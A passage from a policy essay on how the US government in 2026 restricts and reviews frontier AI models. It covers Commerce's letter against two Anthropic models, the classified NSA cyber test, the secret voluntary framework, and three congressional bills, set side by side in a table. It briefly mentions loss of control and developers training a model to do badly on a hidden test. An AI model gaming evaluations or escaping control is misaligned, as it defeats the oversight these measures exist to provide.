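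To get around this problem, law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that each answer from a model, which the user plainly receives, might itself be "technology" if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. A Harvard Law Review blog essay replies that Commerce's letter restricted the two models themselves, not particular answers, and did not name any controlled item the answers would help to make. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

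The government's case seems strongest for the models' weights, which somebody could steal or send abroad, and weakest for ordinary access over the internet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Commerce lifted it after 18 days, so a court had little time to rule while it was in force. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, according to S&P Global. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to cooperate as Anthropic had.

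### The framework nobody outside may read

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration kept the framework private. Observers had expected to read it because the order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework.

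People briefed on the document described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. "National security risks" sounds broader than the order's cyber test, so a dangerous biology model might be covered after all. During the government's 30 days, companies must keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

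The framework excludes open-weight models, which is a serious gap because only a review before release can keep a dangerous open-weight model from the public. But the exclusion protects small developers and researchers, who could not easily keep a model secure for a month.

At the August meeting, officials did not let company representatives scan or photograph the final text, so the firms that had joined relied partly on memory. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) quotes a source who summarized the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". It also reports that the framework has no process for telling the public about incidents.

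Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that firms that officials had not briefed might decline to join simply because they knew too little about it. The text was still secret in mid-October.

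### Why Conner calls it licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the voluntary system had in effect become a license. He made the full argument in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

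Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but his case depends on the order of events. Commerce first forced two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was releasing GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner sees little difference between a request and a requirement if the government chooses the standard, the early users and the release date, and has just shown what it can do to a company.

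OpenAI's own statement is good evidence that the government delayed a release. It does not prove that fear of export controls was the reason, since OpenAI also wanted a workable process for later models and may have shared the concern about cyberattacks. Under a true licensing requirement, a company that released a model without a license would be breaking the law, but nobody has identified a law that Alder would break by ignoring the framework.

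"De facto licensing" therefore describes June and July 2026 well. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also describes the system since then, because they cannot see how officials use the framework. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this as a sign that the country would stay with self-regulation.

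Conner thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to a President holding that power alone and in secret, because the President could approve a friend's model and hold back a rival's. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would address the strongest objection to the June directive and still let officials act quickly.

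### The bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three main federal proposals. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House with four other members on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Its duties increase with the developer's size and include model cards (public descriptions of a model) and risk management plans, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

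Like California's law, the July bill defines catastrophic risk by the scale of harm, setting the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to BillTrack50's (2026) summary. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines an acceptable level of protection, under which a developer must reduce the danger enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This would allow a very useful model that carries some risk, but there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic.

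The July version would have let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a model, even one that a company used only internally. Some incidents would have been reportable even if they caused no harm, including theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model. This version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects.

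Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the three proposals as they stood on 4 December, when none was law. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had compromised on that point.

The proposals differ in when the government can step in. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, openly creating the kind of license that Executive Order 14409 disclaims. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would reach further into companies' work by stationing government evaluators inside them. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models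 do to outsiders and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would begin after 18 months.

### The designs compared

The table includes Commerce's June letter because it is the only federal measure here that took a model off the market.

| Design | Trigger | Dangers covered | Who decides | Public criterion? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations in the interim; 10^23 for biological models | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | Commerce sets the conditions; the developer counts | Yes | Yes, to report |
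| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic harm from weapons, crimes by models or loss of control | Legislature sets the figure; the developer counts | Yes | Yes, to publish and report |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and a large developer | Much the same as California | Legislature sets the figure; the developer counts | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 |
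| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Systemic risks | European Commission | Yes | Yes, to assess and reduce risk |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Score on a cyber test | Cyberattacks | NSA director | No, classified | No |
| Commerce's letter of June 2026 | A letter naming two models | Foreign misuse of cyber capabilities | Commerce | No | Yes, until withdrawn |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models, with duties by developer size | Catastrophic harm | Commerce regulator | Statute would be public | If enacted, but with no federal safety standards |
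| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Dangers that would justify blocking it | Commerce regulator | Statute would be public | If enacted, approval required |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Work by advanced AI developers | Dangerous models and unintended harm to outsiders | Commerce regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Statute would be public | If enacted, mostly after 18 months |

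A cyber test gives up the advance notice that a compute figure provides, but it measures something the government actually fears.

Another option is to regulate large developers instead of particular models or their uses, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act partly do this by adding duties for bigger firms. Such rules can miss a dangerous model from a small company, which is the case a cyber test handles best.

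Executive Order 14409 covers only cyberattacks, so it gave the NSA a task the agency knows how to do. Testers can safely check whether a program broke into a machine, but not whether a novice could have made a pathogen. But the order does not address biological weapons or loss of control, two dangers that the 2023 order named. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from making AI systems behave safely to protecting systems from attack.

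Giving the decision to the NSA has a similar trade-off. Ropes & Gray (2026) contrasts the NSA, an intelligence agency, with a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows more about real attacks than almost anyone and can compare the flaws a model finds with those it already keeps secret. But it also has its own uses for a model that breaks into foreign networks, so it is not a neutral judge of when the public should have one.

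Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to do badly on the exact test, and it hides from attackers which skills worry the government most. But it also prevents companies from checking their own position or disputing a decision. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that officials could widen or narrow the category without telling anyone. The government could keep most of the benefit with fewer of these drawbacks by publishing the types of task and the required performance while keeping the test questions secret, as examiners do. It has not explained why the threshold itself needs to be classified.

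Supporters of the voluntary design value the institutions it creates. IAPS sees the classified benchmarks as part of a foundation the government will need as models improve, and voluntary cooperation let officials start within weeks. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, agrees about the foundation but faults the order for not making participation mandatory. A company with a worrying model can stay out, and even when a company takes part, 30 days may be too short to find every danger in its model.

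The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would close that gap, but it would need a standard for refusing approval, enough testers to avoid long delays, and a way for companies to appeal. A badly run system could hold back a model that hospitals need to repair their software while attackers abroad used an equivalent one.

Officials could have combined compulsory reporting with early testing. The 2023 order let the government require answers from companies but did not give its testers access to their models. The 2026 order offers that access without the power to compel answers. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was still available in June 2026, and Commerce could have used it to question every large developer about the cyber capabilities of its upcoming models. The NSA could then have used the answers to decide which models to request for testing.
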